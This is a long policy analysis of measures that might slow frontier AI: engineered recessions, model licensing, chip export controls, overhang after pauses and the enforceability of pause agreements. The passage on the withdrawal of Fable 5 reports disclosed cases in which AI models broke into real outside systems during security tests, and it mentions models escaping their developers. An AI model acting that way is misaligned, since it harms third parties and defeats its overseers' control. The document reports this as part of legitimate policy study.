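### Softening the blow

If a halt weakened demand, the Fed could also reduce the damage by cutting interest rates, which would help homebuilders and other borrowers hire the people AI companies no longer needed. With its policy rate just under 4%, the Fed has room for large cuts. It could start by abandoning the increases it was planning in late 2026, when one Fed official thought the economy was "inching toward dangers of overheat" (Rawat, 2026, *Fed's Goolsbee Warns AI Data Center Boom Could Overheat US Economy*). Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) also treats monetary policy as the main way to steady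 the economy if AI spending slows.

Furman's $420 billion already accounts for some of this, because the Fed in his simulation cuts rates as output falls. Congress could do more. Bivens recommends higher unemployment benefits, food aid and child tax credits, since poorer families quickly spend what they receive. If each extra dollar of aid raised output by a dollar, filling the gap in Furman's simulation would cost about $170 billion in the first year and $250 billion in the second. Bivens warns that recent cuts to food aid and to Medicaid, the health programme for poorer Americans, have weakened the support that starts automatically in a downturn.

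A government that wants a recession can't replace the lost spending, because that would defeat the purpose. A legal cap on chips avoids this conflict, because lower interest rates don't let anyone exceed the cap. Lower rates would partly offset a tax on chips, so the tax would have to be a little higher.

A government can also announce a control in advance, which gives the Fed time to prepare. But share prices would fall on the day of the announcement, and rate cuts take a year or more to have their full effect.

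Krugman, in *Warning*, doubts that the Fed could prevent a recession if the technology boom collapsed. The Fed cut its rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, after the dot-com crash, and a recession happened anyway. But that recession lasted only eight months and was mild by historical standards. Krugman mainly argues that rate cuts can't rescue the AI industry itself, but they wouldn't need to after a deliberate halt.

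## Licensing and export controls

Governments restrict exports of AI chips, and since June 2026 the US government has in effect licensed some AI models. Nobody has shown that either measure has delayed frontier AI. Requiring a licence to release a model keeps it from customers until the licence is granted, but its developer can keep building the next one. Chip export controls slow labs in the countries they cover and may slightly speed up labs elsewhere. Requiring a licence to train a model would slow frontier development more directly, but no leading AI country appears to do this.

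### What a licence involves

A licensing system needs a threshold that determines which models it covers, a set of tests for those models, and an official who decides whether they pass. It also needs conditions for licensed companies and a way to revoke their licences.

The easiest threshold to apply is training compute, because a company can calculate it before training begins. Like caps on training runs, a compute threshold tracks danger less closely as methods improve. A threshold based on what a model can do tracks danger more closely, but the model has to be built before anyone can test it.

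Tests cost little by the industry's standards. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports more than 700,000 hours of chip time, measured in A100s, an older Nvidia chip, on automated attempts to defeat the model's safeguards. At $1.50 an hour, a plausible rental price, that is about $1 million. Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of its Fable 5 model before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If they spent 5,000 hours at $200 an hour, that would be another $1 million.

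If a lab finishes a better model every four months and approval takes 30 days, customers spend a quarter of each cycle using an older model than they could have had. The delay doesn't grow with each release, so the tenth model is also only 30 days late.

Licence conditions can make a model less useful or more expensive to run. A regulator might require the developer to block risky requests, record what customers do, or sell only to named organisations. Anthropic already kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study misuse, and said this had real costs for its business.

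Withdrawal disrupts customers most, because they have already built their work around the model. It also works only while the developer controls the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose that control once they publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

### Licences to train and licences to release

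In the United States, a company must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it first tests a new drug on people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. It needs a separate approval to sell the drug, and the agency usually takes ten months or more to decide.

An AI company waiting for a release licence can still use the new model itself, for example to run research agents. It may also have more compute for research. In Gan's model, a lab devotes 45% of its compute to customers and 50% to making models more capable. If being unable to sell its newest model freed a fifth of the customers' share, the lab could have 18% more compute for capability research. It would also lose revenue, which would reduce its later chip purchases. Overall, the wait could speed up or slow down frontier progress, and the net effect is probably small.

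Requiring a licence for each large training run could cause a substantial delay. If a lab had to wait 30 days before each run, a four-month cycle would take five months. In two years the lab would complete 4.8 cycles instead of six, which would put it 4.8 months behind. That is close to the longest delay such a rule could cause, and a lab that applied early, while still preparing the run, might lose no time. A lab could also use the wait to improve its methods, which would weaken the rule just as it would weaken a cap on single training runs.

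A regulator could prevent early applications by refusing to consider a new training run until it had test results from the previous model. It would need those results anyway, because the new model would not exist yet.

### The events of June and July 2026

The US government came close to licensing AI model releases in the summer of 2026, without a new law from Congress. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

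The order directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The public could wait longer than 30 days, since that limit covers only the period before the partners get access. The order also states that it doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

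In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model and provided no new money. It also warned that a voluntary system would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to selected partners working on defensive security. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including those who worked for Anthropic, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

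The government was using a power designed for exports. An "is-informed letter" tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), treating a model itself as a controlled item was new, as was treating giving someone access to it as an export. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted at the time that the government had not published the directive.

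On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, which it and the government considered about as capable as Mythos 5. At the government's request, OpenAI at first offered it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes these partners as government-approved. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them.

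The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn them. A week later, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 generally on 9 July, 13 days after its limited launch, according to Holmberg (2026) in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

Officials finished the voluntary framework by 1 August but refused to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but not open models, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) reports that the non-profit Protect Democracy has gone to court for more information.

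Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. Conner sees the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Conner's October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether companies may share models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

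Conner's description seems fair. A company that has seen a rival lose its main product in an afternoon will probably treat a government request as an order. But one withdrawal and one limited launch are too few to show how the system will handle later models.

### What the withdrawal achieved

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code.

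If that is right, attackers lost only what they could get elsewhere, and the 19 days removed almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. It says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. But the government has not published evidence for either side.

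The episode led to a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic could presumably have added the filter without withdrawing the model from all users for 19 days.

Early access is supposed to reduce risk by letting defenders fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts this will be easy, because finding flaws is often the simple part and many organisations are slow to install fixes. If defenders fixed 2% of the remaining flaws each day, a 30-day head start would remove 45% of the flaws. At 0.5% a day, it would remove only 14%.

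Outsiders can't easily check what the tests achieve either. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect.

There is even less evidence about loss of control. The order's tests measure whether a model can hack, which a model that escaped its developers might need to do, but they don't appear to measure whether it would try. A release review also comes too late to prevent accidents inside a lab, because a company can run security tests without a release licence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes four cases, which the company disclosed between July and September 2026, in which its models broke into real outside systems during such tests.

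The June letter may have accidentally slowed Anthropic's research, since its foreign staff could not use the new models for two weeks. Any delay was limited to that company and was at most two weeks.

The lack of evidence does not settle whether the withdrawal was justified, because a very small reduction in risk would have been enough. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If 300 million users would each have paid $3 to keep it for the 19 days, the loss was $900 million, or about $2.60 per American. At $10 million per life, the withdrawal was worth that much if it lowered each American's risk of dying in a catastrophe by 1 in 4 million. Nobody could measure a change that small, or rule out that the withdrawal raised the risk by the same amount.

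### Medicines and nuclear reactors

Judging by medicines, most of the expense of licensing is probably in gathering evidence. The FDA charges a little over $4 million to review a typical application for a new drug. Olivier Wouters, Martin McKee and Jeroen Luyten estimated in 2020 that developing a new medicine costs a median of $985 million, including failures. Much of that is spent on trials, although companies would run some trials even if no regulator required them.

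A licence can also slow a whole field. In 1962 Congress began requiring proof that new drugs worked, not only that they were safe. Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that consumers lost more from this than they gained from avoiding ineffective ones. Other economists think promising discoveries were becoming scarcer anyway. Someone who wants to slow frontier AI would want a licence to cause a fall of that size, but in the drug industry it took a demanding standard of proof.

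The wait also depends on how many reviewers the regulator can afford. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more staff, and typical approval times fell from about two years to about one. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 years had been lost to drugs that later proved unsafe. That result is a reason to avoid slow reviews of useful products, but it applies less well to AI, because an AI catastrophe could harm everyone and not only the people who use the product.

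Nuclear power shows how expensive a licence can become. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million working hours preparing an application for approval of one design. The regulator's technical review took almost three and a half years. At the pace of 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best AI models would double about six times in that period. A review that slow would in effect ban new models, since each model would be obsolete before it got its licence.

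### Protection for large companies

A fixed licensing cost is easier for a large company to bear. If an application cost $10 million, it would take 0.1% of annual revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 20% at one that earns $50 million. A high licensing threshold would exempt most small companies, but it would not help a start-up that wanted to compete at the frontier.

Secret rules add to the disadvantage for smaller developers. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework. Officials had previewed it with selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. Semafor reported that companies that weren't briefed might not volunteer for review because they know too little about it.

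Some evidence from medical devices suggests that clear rules help. Ariel Stern's *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first device of its kind took 34% (7.2 months) longer to get through American approval than later ones, and that small companies were less likely to be first. Approval times fell considerably once the regulator had published objective guidelines. Tech Policy Press suggests a similar approach for AI, in which officials could keep the detailed tests secret but publish a compute or capability threshold so that developers know whether the review applies to them.

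Protecting large companies from competition could also reduce risk. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing the same resources among fewer firms weakens the pressure to put speed before safety. But this gives more power to those firms and to the officials who license them. Conner worries that a president could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's for political reasons without outsiders knowing.

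### How chip controls affect the race

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the June restrictions on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Chip export controls, by contrast, are meant to slow foreign rivals without restricting American labs.

The United States has required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended controls to most of the world, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it and promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* considered options including stricter licensing worldwide and new controls on Southeast Asia to prevent smuggling.

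A shortage of chips slows Chinese labs, but other buyers can get the chips that China can't buy. China accounted for 13% of Nvidia's sales in the financial year that ended in January 2025. If chips are scarce and other buyers take that 13%, they get 15% more than before. Over two years this would bring frontier AI forward by about 1.3 months, calculated in the same way as the delay from the reference recession. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of the chips Nvidia sold to China were less powerful models that American labs didn't want.

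Chip controls therefore either have no direct effect on the pace of the frontier or speed it up slightly. The argument that they reduce risk depends on what the leader does with a longer lead. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In Gan's model, if a lab stops making its AI more capable for the first seven months but continues its safety research as usual, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. A ten-month halt lowers it to about 45%. Three extra months of lead could therefore reduce the risk by about nine percentage points, but only if the leader halted capability work for its entire lead.

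*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives some support to the idea that a longer lead helps. In its model of an AI race, a team can take more precautions when it is further ahead. The danger also rises with "enmity", meaning how bad each team thinks it would be if another team won. Chip controls could increase both the lead and the enmity. China's response to new American controls in December 2024 suggests that controls do increase enmity. One day later, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons.

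American labs have not obviously used their lead to be more cautious. They compete with one another as well as with China, and a lab that waits seven months can lose its customers to another American company long before a Chinese one catches up. A longer national lead makes it easier for a government to slow all its labs together. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could slow down alone for about a year.

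Controls also give China a reason to build its own chips. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. But the Chinese government had set targets for domestic chips in 2015, years before the controls, and Chinese factories have struggled to replace Nvidia. A Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. The controls probably create a shortage in China now but make it less dependent on American chips in the long run. That trade is good if dangerous AI is a few years away, but not if it is 20 years away.

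### The November 2026 rule

Chinese labs can use American chips without importing them by renting time in data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Applying the requirement to the chips may help the government avoid the question, raised in June, of whether remote access counts as an export.

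The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips. If every release improved its models by the same amount, Moonshot would then progress at half its old speed and fall another 12 months behind over two years. But a model that takes twice as long may be a bigger improvement, which would shorten the extra lag.

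This forecast assumes that access ends completely. The rule allows licences and covers only data centres that supply a significant amount, so its effect should be smaller. By early December, the rule had been in force for barely two weeks, which is too short to measure its effect.

Chinese labs can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. A lab that relies on distilling American models can narrow the gap with fewer chips but will struggle to get ahead. It would also slow down if American labs did, so the usual assumption that a rival would continue at full speed may be too pessimistic.

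### Smuggling

Smuggling weakens the controls by an unknown amount. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At the speed assumed earlier for training runs, 140,000 chips in one place could perform 10²⁷ operations in about seven months. In practice the chips would be split among many buyers, few of whom could run them as one machine.

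Court cases confirm large-scale smuggling but can't show the total. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. On 3 December 2026, Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. He said Nvidia itself had complied with the controls.

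Renting chips abroad was legal until recently, so labs had less reason to smuggle them. The new rule could therefore increase smuggling. Inspectors would also have to find out who is using a data centre, and it is easier for a customer to hide behind a shell company than for a smuggler to hide a shipment of servers.

### What chip controls cost

Chipmakers bear much of the cost of export controls through lost sales. When the United States began requiring licences to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China under earlier limits, the company took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter for stock and orders it could no longer use. The loss was large because the chip had few other buyers. Nvidia loses much less when the same factories can make chips for American customers instead.

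In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The suppliers lost a combined $130 billion in market value, and their profits and employment fell. The study covers many kinds of technology, so controls on AI chips account for only part of the loss. The fall in market value also reflects what investors expected at the time, which may differ from what happened.

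### Cost per month of delay

The figures for licences and chip controls rest on much weaker evidence than those for the recession, because nobody has observed how much either measure delays AI. The table combines the assumptions above over two years and leaves out the benefits of AI that any delay postpones.

| Measure | Delay to frontier AI | Cost | Cost per month of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to release, after a 30-day review | None directly | Customers get each new model later | No credible estimate |
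| Licence to train, after a 30-day wait | Up to 4.8 months | Up to $15 billion | $3 billion or more |
| Chip export controls | None, or a small acceleration | Perhaps $50 billion | Not applicable |
| Reference recession, if chip purchases fall by 15% | 1.5 months | $2.0 trillion | Over $1.3 trillion |

The $15 billion estimate for training licences is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that five labs each make six applications, and that every application costs as much as NuScale's. The length of the delay is much less certain, because a lab that applied early could avoid most of it. Even so, licensing would have to delay AI by only about eight hours to match the recession's cost per month of delay.

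The cost of chip controls can be estimated from the size of the Chinese market, which Huang has put at about $50 billion a year. If half of that would have been profit, and Nvidia could sell none of the chips elsewhere, it would lose $50 billion in profit over two years. If Moonshot's forecast came true for every Chinese lab, that would be about $4 billion for each additional month China fell behind. The controls would not delay frontier AI unless American labs also slowed down, so the cost of slowing them has to be added.

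## How long each measure can hold and how it is undone

Officials may be able to withdraw an order in a day, while the damage it did lasts for years. If AI development catches up as soon as the order ends, it will not have produced the lasting delay its supporters wanted.

Most orders are easy to withdraw. In March 2020 the Fed cut its policy rate by 1.5 percentage points in two emergency decisions less than two weeks apart. Anthropic's models returned the day after the government lifted the controls that had kept them offline for 19 days. Export controls are a partial exception, because the United States could lift them overnight but China would keep any chip factories it had built in response.

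### How recessions leave scars

Hysteresis is a lasting loss of output caused by a temporary recession. Growth returns to its old rate but starts from a lower level, and without a period of unusually fast growth to catch up, output stays below its old path. Unemployed workers lose skills or stop looking for jobs, and firms never make up the investment and research they cancelled.

*Hysteresis and Business Cycles* (Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, 2023) reviews evidence on how far output stays below its earlier path after a crisis. In a sample of 190 countries, the loss was about 5% after a balance-of-payments crisis, when a country runs short of foreign currency. It was 10% after a banking crisis and 15% when both happened together. After the 2008 crisis, the average loss across 23 countries was 8.4%.

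A deliberate recession need not involve a banking crisis, so a study by Olivier Blanchard, Eugenio Cerutti and Lawrence Summers is more relevant. They examined 122 recessions in 23 advanced economies and found that about 70% left output below its earlier trend. Recessions that came from weak demand, including some that central banks probably caused on purpose to lower inflation, were almost as likely as the others to do so.

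A gap in output after a recession doesn't prove that the recession caused it. A slowdown in technology could cause both, and US productivity growth was already weakening before 2007. Cerra and colleagues doubt that slower technology explains the whole gap, since output fell behind in all the advanced economies at once, and fell further behind where the financial crisis was worse.

Interest rates offer a cleaner test, because a country that pegs its currency to a larger country's has to follow that country's interest rates regardless of conditions in its own economy. *Does Monetary Policy Have Long-Run Effects?* (Jordà, Singh and Taylor, 2023) used such episodes in 17 advanced economies between 1900 and 2015. It found that an unexpected rise of one percentage point left output about 5% lower after 12 years. Unexpected cuts brought no lasting gain, so a central bank probably can't reverse the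 loss by lowering rates afterwards.

That estimate is too large to scale up. At that rate, a five-point rise would lower output by 25%, roughly as much as it fell in the United States during the Great Depression. Cerra and colleagues report a smaller effect, about 2.5% per point, in data since the Second World War. The results also come mostly from smaller countries with pegged currencies, although the economists found similar effects for the United States using other methods.

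Deeper slowdowns seem to do much more lasting damage. *The scarring effects of deep contractions* (Aikman, Drehmann and colleagues, 2022) ranked years of weak growth in 24 countries since 1970. The worst 5% left GDP about 4.75% lower a decade later. Those between the 15th and 20th percentiles left it about 1.05% lower, and milder ones had no detectable lasting effect. Deep recessions that followed tight monetary policy also did lasting damage.

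The reference recession would probably be deep enough. Annual US growth is usually within about two percentage points of its average, so a year in which output drops 4% below trend would be in roughly the worst 5% of years.

The United States, however, has tended to recover better than most countries. Some studies in the review find that the permanent effect of US recessions is small after allowing for a strong rebound. *Measuring Macroeconomic Stars* (Gonzalez-Astudillo, Laforte and Lepetit, 2026) finds sizeable scars in US data from 1987 to 2024, but they eventually fade in the model.

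A permanent loss of 0.5% of GDP is therefore a modest assumption. The table uses today's GDP, without discounting, to show how long the permanent loss alone would take to exceed the $2.0 trillion that the reference recession costs in its first two years.

| Permanent loss of GDP | Basis | Loss per year | Time to exceed $2.0 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Assumption | $170 billion | 12 years |
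| 1.05% | Aikman and colleagues, moderately severe contractions | $350 billion | Just under 6 years |
| 4.75% | Aikman and colleagues, worst 5% | $1.6 trillion | 15 months |

If the 0.5% loss halved every ten years, the cumulative loss would exceed $2.0 trillion after about 26 years. If it lasted forever, the future losses would be worth $3.4 trillion today at an interest rate of 5%. The recession would then cost $5.4 trillion, or $15,700 per American, and the break-even risk reduction would rise from 0.06 to 0.16 percentage points.

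The lasting economic damage from a slowdown would delay AI almost no further. If chip purchases also stayed 0.5% lower forever, AI would arrive about a day and a half later, because research compute doubles about every seven months.

Economists disagree about which losses last. Jordà and colleagues find that hours worked recover, while productivity and the stock of machines and buildings do not. *Estimating Hysteresis Effects* (Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues, 2025) finds that some US recessions permanently lower employment and investment but hardly affect output per worker, and that the least productive workers suffer most. *Hysteresis and the Role of Downward Nominal Wage Rigidity* (Ahn and Eo, 2025) finds that some US states recover fully from a recession while others have persistent job losses. If the damage is mainly to employment, most of it falls on people who have nothing to do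 with AI.

### What happens when a limit ends

A targeted control does less lasting damage than an economy-wide slowdown, but much of the delay may be lost when the control ends, because developers can then use the progress in chips and methods that built up while it was in force.

In an example with invented numbers, a lab's best model improves each year as if its training compute had grown sixfold. A bigger budget contributes a factor of two, chips that do more per dollar a factor of 1.5, and better methods another factor of two. A government then forbids any model stronger than today's for one year.

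1. During the year, chip designers and researchers carry on as usual.
2. When the ban ends, the old budget buys 1.5 times as much compute, and methods are twice as good. The lab's first new training run is therefore worth three times its last one.
3. Because growth compounds, a threefold gain is what the lab would normally achieve in 7.4 months. It makes up 7.4 of the 12 months in a single training run, and only 4.6 months of delay survive.

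| What continues during the year | Jump when the ban ends | Delay that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, methods and budgets | 6 times | None |
| Chips and methods | 3 times | 4.6 months |
| Chips and methods, at half their usual pace | 1.7 times | 8.3 months |
| Nothing | None | 12 months |

The research group AI Impacts, in *Cruxes for overhang*, expects AI progress to catch up partly, but not fully, after a limit is lifted. Labs learn from each training run, so a very large run goes better if they did a fairly large one the year before. A lab under a limit also earns less from new models, so it has less to spend. But Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that better methods may attract more money. That would make the jump after the limit bigger.

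This rebound could cause a short, early pause to shorten felipecalerof's critical window. The harm is greatest if the pause ends just before the window opens, because with a longer gap the rebound would be over by then. Suppose models would normally take 12 months to pass through the window, and the lab in the example needs three months for its first big training run. The lab makes 7.4 months of normal progress in that time, so models pass through the window in 7.6 months and researchers lose more than a third of their most useful time.

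felipecalerof accepts that a full pause could still be right in some cases, for example if the danger arrives suddenly and nothing gives warning of it.

### Whether chips would keep improving

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a post written in 2023 and published later, objects that a pause also weakens demand for nearly everything AI progress needs. Chipmakers would invest less in new designs and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Many steps also have to happen in order, so labs could not take them all at once when the pause ended.

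A commenter replied that if each new generation of graphics card is four times as good as the last and three generations appear during a three-year pause, a dollar will buy 64 times as much compute at the end. Equal progress in methods would raise the gain in effective compute to 4,096 times, and an eightfold rise in spending would bring it to about 32,000 times.

This overstates the jump. The fourfold figure compares two cards that Nvidia released two years apart, so three years would bring only one and a half generations, or a factor of eight. Equal progress in methods would raise that to 64, and the rise in spending would bring it to about 500. Releasing that much progress at once would still be dangerous.

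The commenter argued more convincingly that demand for chips would hold up, because people would still want them to run existing models and a ban on the largest training runs would not restrict other research. felipecalerof thinks chip progress would continue almost unchanged through a six-month pause but might slow under a five-year cap, because chipmakers improve by producing in volume. So a short limit probably leaves a larger overhang per month than a long one does.

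Historical cases are not much help in predicting whether AI would catch up quickly after a restriction ended. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for such catch-up in other technologies. One case is the treaties that limited the great powers' fleets between the world wars. The LessWrong version of the study reports that US naval tonnage seems to show catch-up, and perhaps Italian tonnage, but no other great power's does. Rearmament could explain even this catch-up, since countries preparing for a coming war would build ships quickly anyway.

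A recession should leave less unused technology behind than targeted controls would, because AI companies would keep running all their chips and using better methods as they appeared. Chipmakers would also have fewer orders and less money for new designs. However, the money that investors held back could build up.

This advantage is small because the recession causes a delay of only about 1.5 months. Even if none of that delay were lost, the one-year ban in the example would leave a delay about three times as long, 4.6 months, after its rebound.

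### Agreements have a clock

Overhang also makes a limit harder to enforce while it is in place, because breaking it becomes cheaper and more rewarding as chips and methods improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyzes this problem for two rival countries that agree to pause.

One country leads another by six months. The follower gets about 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

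When both countries pause, neither country's model improves, but each country's compute keeps doubling every six months. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause therefore has more compute to close the same gap. It needs 12 months if it starts on the first day, 8.6 months if it waits a year and 5.7 months if it waits two years. Inspectors who take ten months to detect cheating would catch the follower in time if it started on the first day, but not if it waited a year.

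Gan then asks when both countries would want to keep to the agreement. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 if its rival discovers the cheating in time and the race resumes. Cheating has the higher expected payoff unless the rival has at least a 32% chance of discovering it in time. Inspectors who have 12 months to discover cheating need a 3.2% chance of finding it each month. With 5.7 months, they need a 6.7% chance, which takes about twice as much monitoring.

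In Gan's example, each country loses 1.8 from that much monitoring but gains only 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so both would rather race. The agreement reaches this point in month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
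| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never can |
| A country needs two months to restart its own programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

A longer pause removes much more risk. In the model, the probability of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 27% if both pause for 12 months and continue their safety research. It falls to 7% with a 24-month pause and 2.3% with a 36-month pause. If the dangerous period of development lasts 36 months instead of 18, those last two figures rise to 26% and 10%. In the main example, the agreement stops being worth keeping about five months before a 24-month pause would end.

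These low risks also hold only if the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other. If the other country completes its programme anyway, the risk is 79% after a 24-month pause, compared with 99% in a race.

The payoffs are invented, and the dates are sensitive to them. When Gan uses the model's own risks instead, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so deadly that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, so its threat to restart doesn't deter cheating. If the risk from AI at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the agreement fails almost immediately, because cooperation is worth less to both sides.

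As long as compute keeps growing, the conclusion that time will run out is more reliable than any estimate of when. This is a problem for the AI Futures Project, whose plan includes a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040. Renewing the agreement would not restore the lost time, because the extra chips would still exist. A treaty that stopped compute growth would also stop the countdown, but felipecalerof thinks that blocking new chip factories would do overwhelming collateral damage.

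### Rules that outlast their reason

A limit can also last too long. If researchers solve the safety problem, or AI proves less dangerous than people feared, each further month of the limit would delay medical and economic gains for no benefit. Companies that already have licences may want to keep the limit because it holds back competitors.

An expiry date forces lawmakers to decide again, though they may renew the rule. Britain brought back its income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure, and Parliament still has to renew it every year. But the US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004, after ten years, because Congress did not extend it.

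If a ban on AI training has a fixed end date, labs can stockpile chips and prepare their largest training runs for that day, and investors have little reason to leave in the meantime. A fixed date makes the rule less likely to outlast its purpose, but it probably makes the rebound larger. It also helps in an agreement between rival countries, because a country that cheats near the end doesn't have time to catch up before the other restarts.

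felipecalerof suggests automatic triggers, since AI could move faster than officials can. A limit could tighten when tests reveal a dangerous ability, or when the share of a lab's compute that goes to its own research agents passes a set level. It could loosen in the same way. But companies would have a strong reason to keep the measured number on the right side of the line, and a trigger that lifts a limit all at once releases the whole overhang, just as an expiry date does.

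Scheduled reviews let officials use evidence that nobody had when they wrote the rule. Gan's results suggest holding reviews more often as a pause goes on, and requiring faster detection each time. But reviews are slow and may end in deadlock, so the rule has to specify what happens if officials can't agree.

A compute cap that rises on a schedule unless officials change it is probably the best default. AI Impacts prefers this to a cap that ends, because expiry, repeal or a court ruling could remove a fixed cap suddenly. If a lab would normally double its compute every seven months, lifting a fixed cap after two years would let its compute jump almost elevenfold. If the cap had instead doubled every 14 months, the jump would be about threefold.

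## Who could order each measure, and who would oppose it

The Federal Reserve could cause a recession without anyone's approval, but it has no legal authority to do so for the sake of AI safety, and few people would support it. Limits on data centres are popular, and New York and many towns have already adopted some. But most of that support comes from anger about electricity bills, water use and noise, so the resulting rules may do little to reduce catastrophic risk.

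### A recession without a mandate

The Fed's mandate to pursue full employment and stable prices does not extend to AI risk. Twelve officials vote on rates: seven governors, whom the president nominates, and five presidents of regional Fed banks. Raising rates by the five points assumed for the reference recession would require at least seven of them to vote for a policy rate near 9% while inflation was between 2% and 3%. An official could argue that the employment mandate covers preventing human extinction, but by that reasoning it would also cover pandemics and nuclear weapons.

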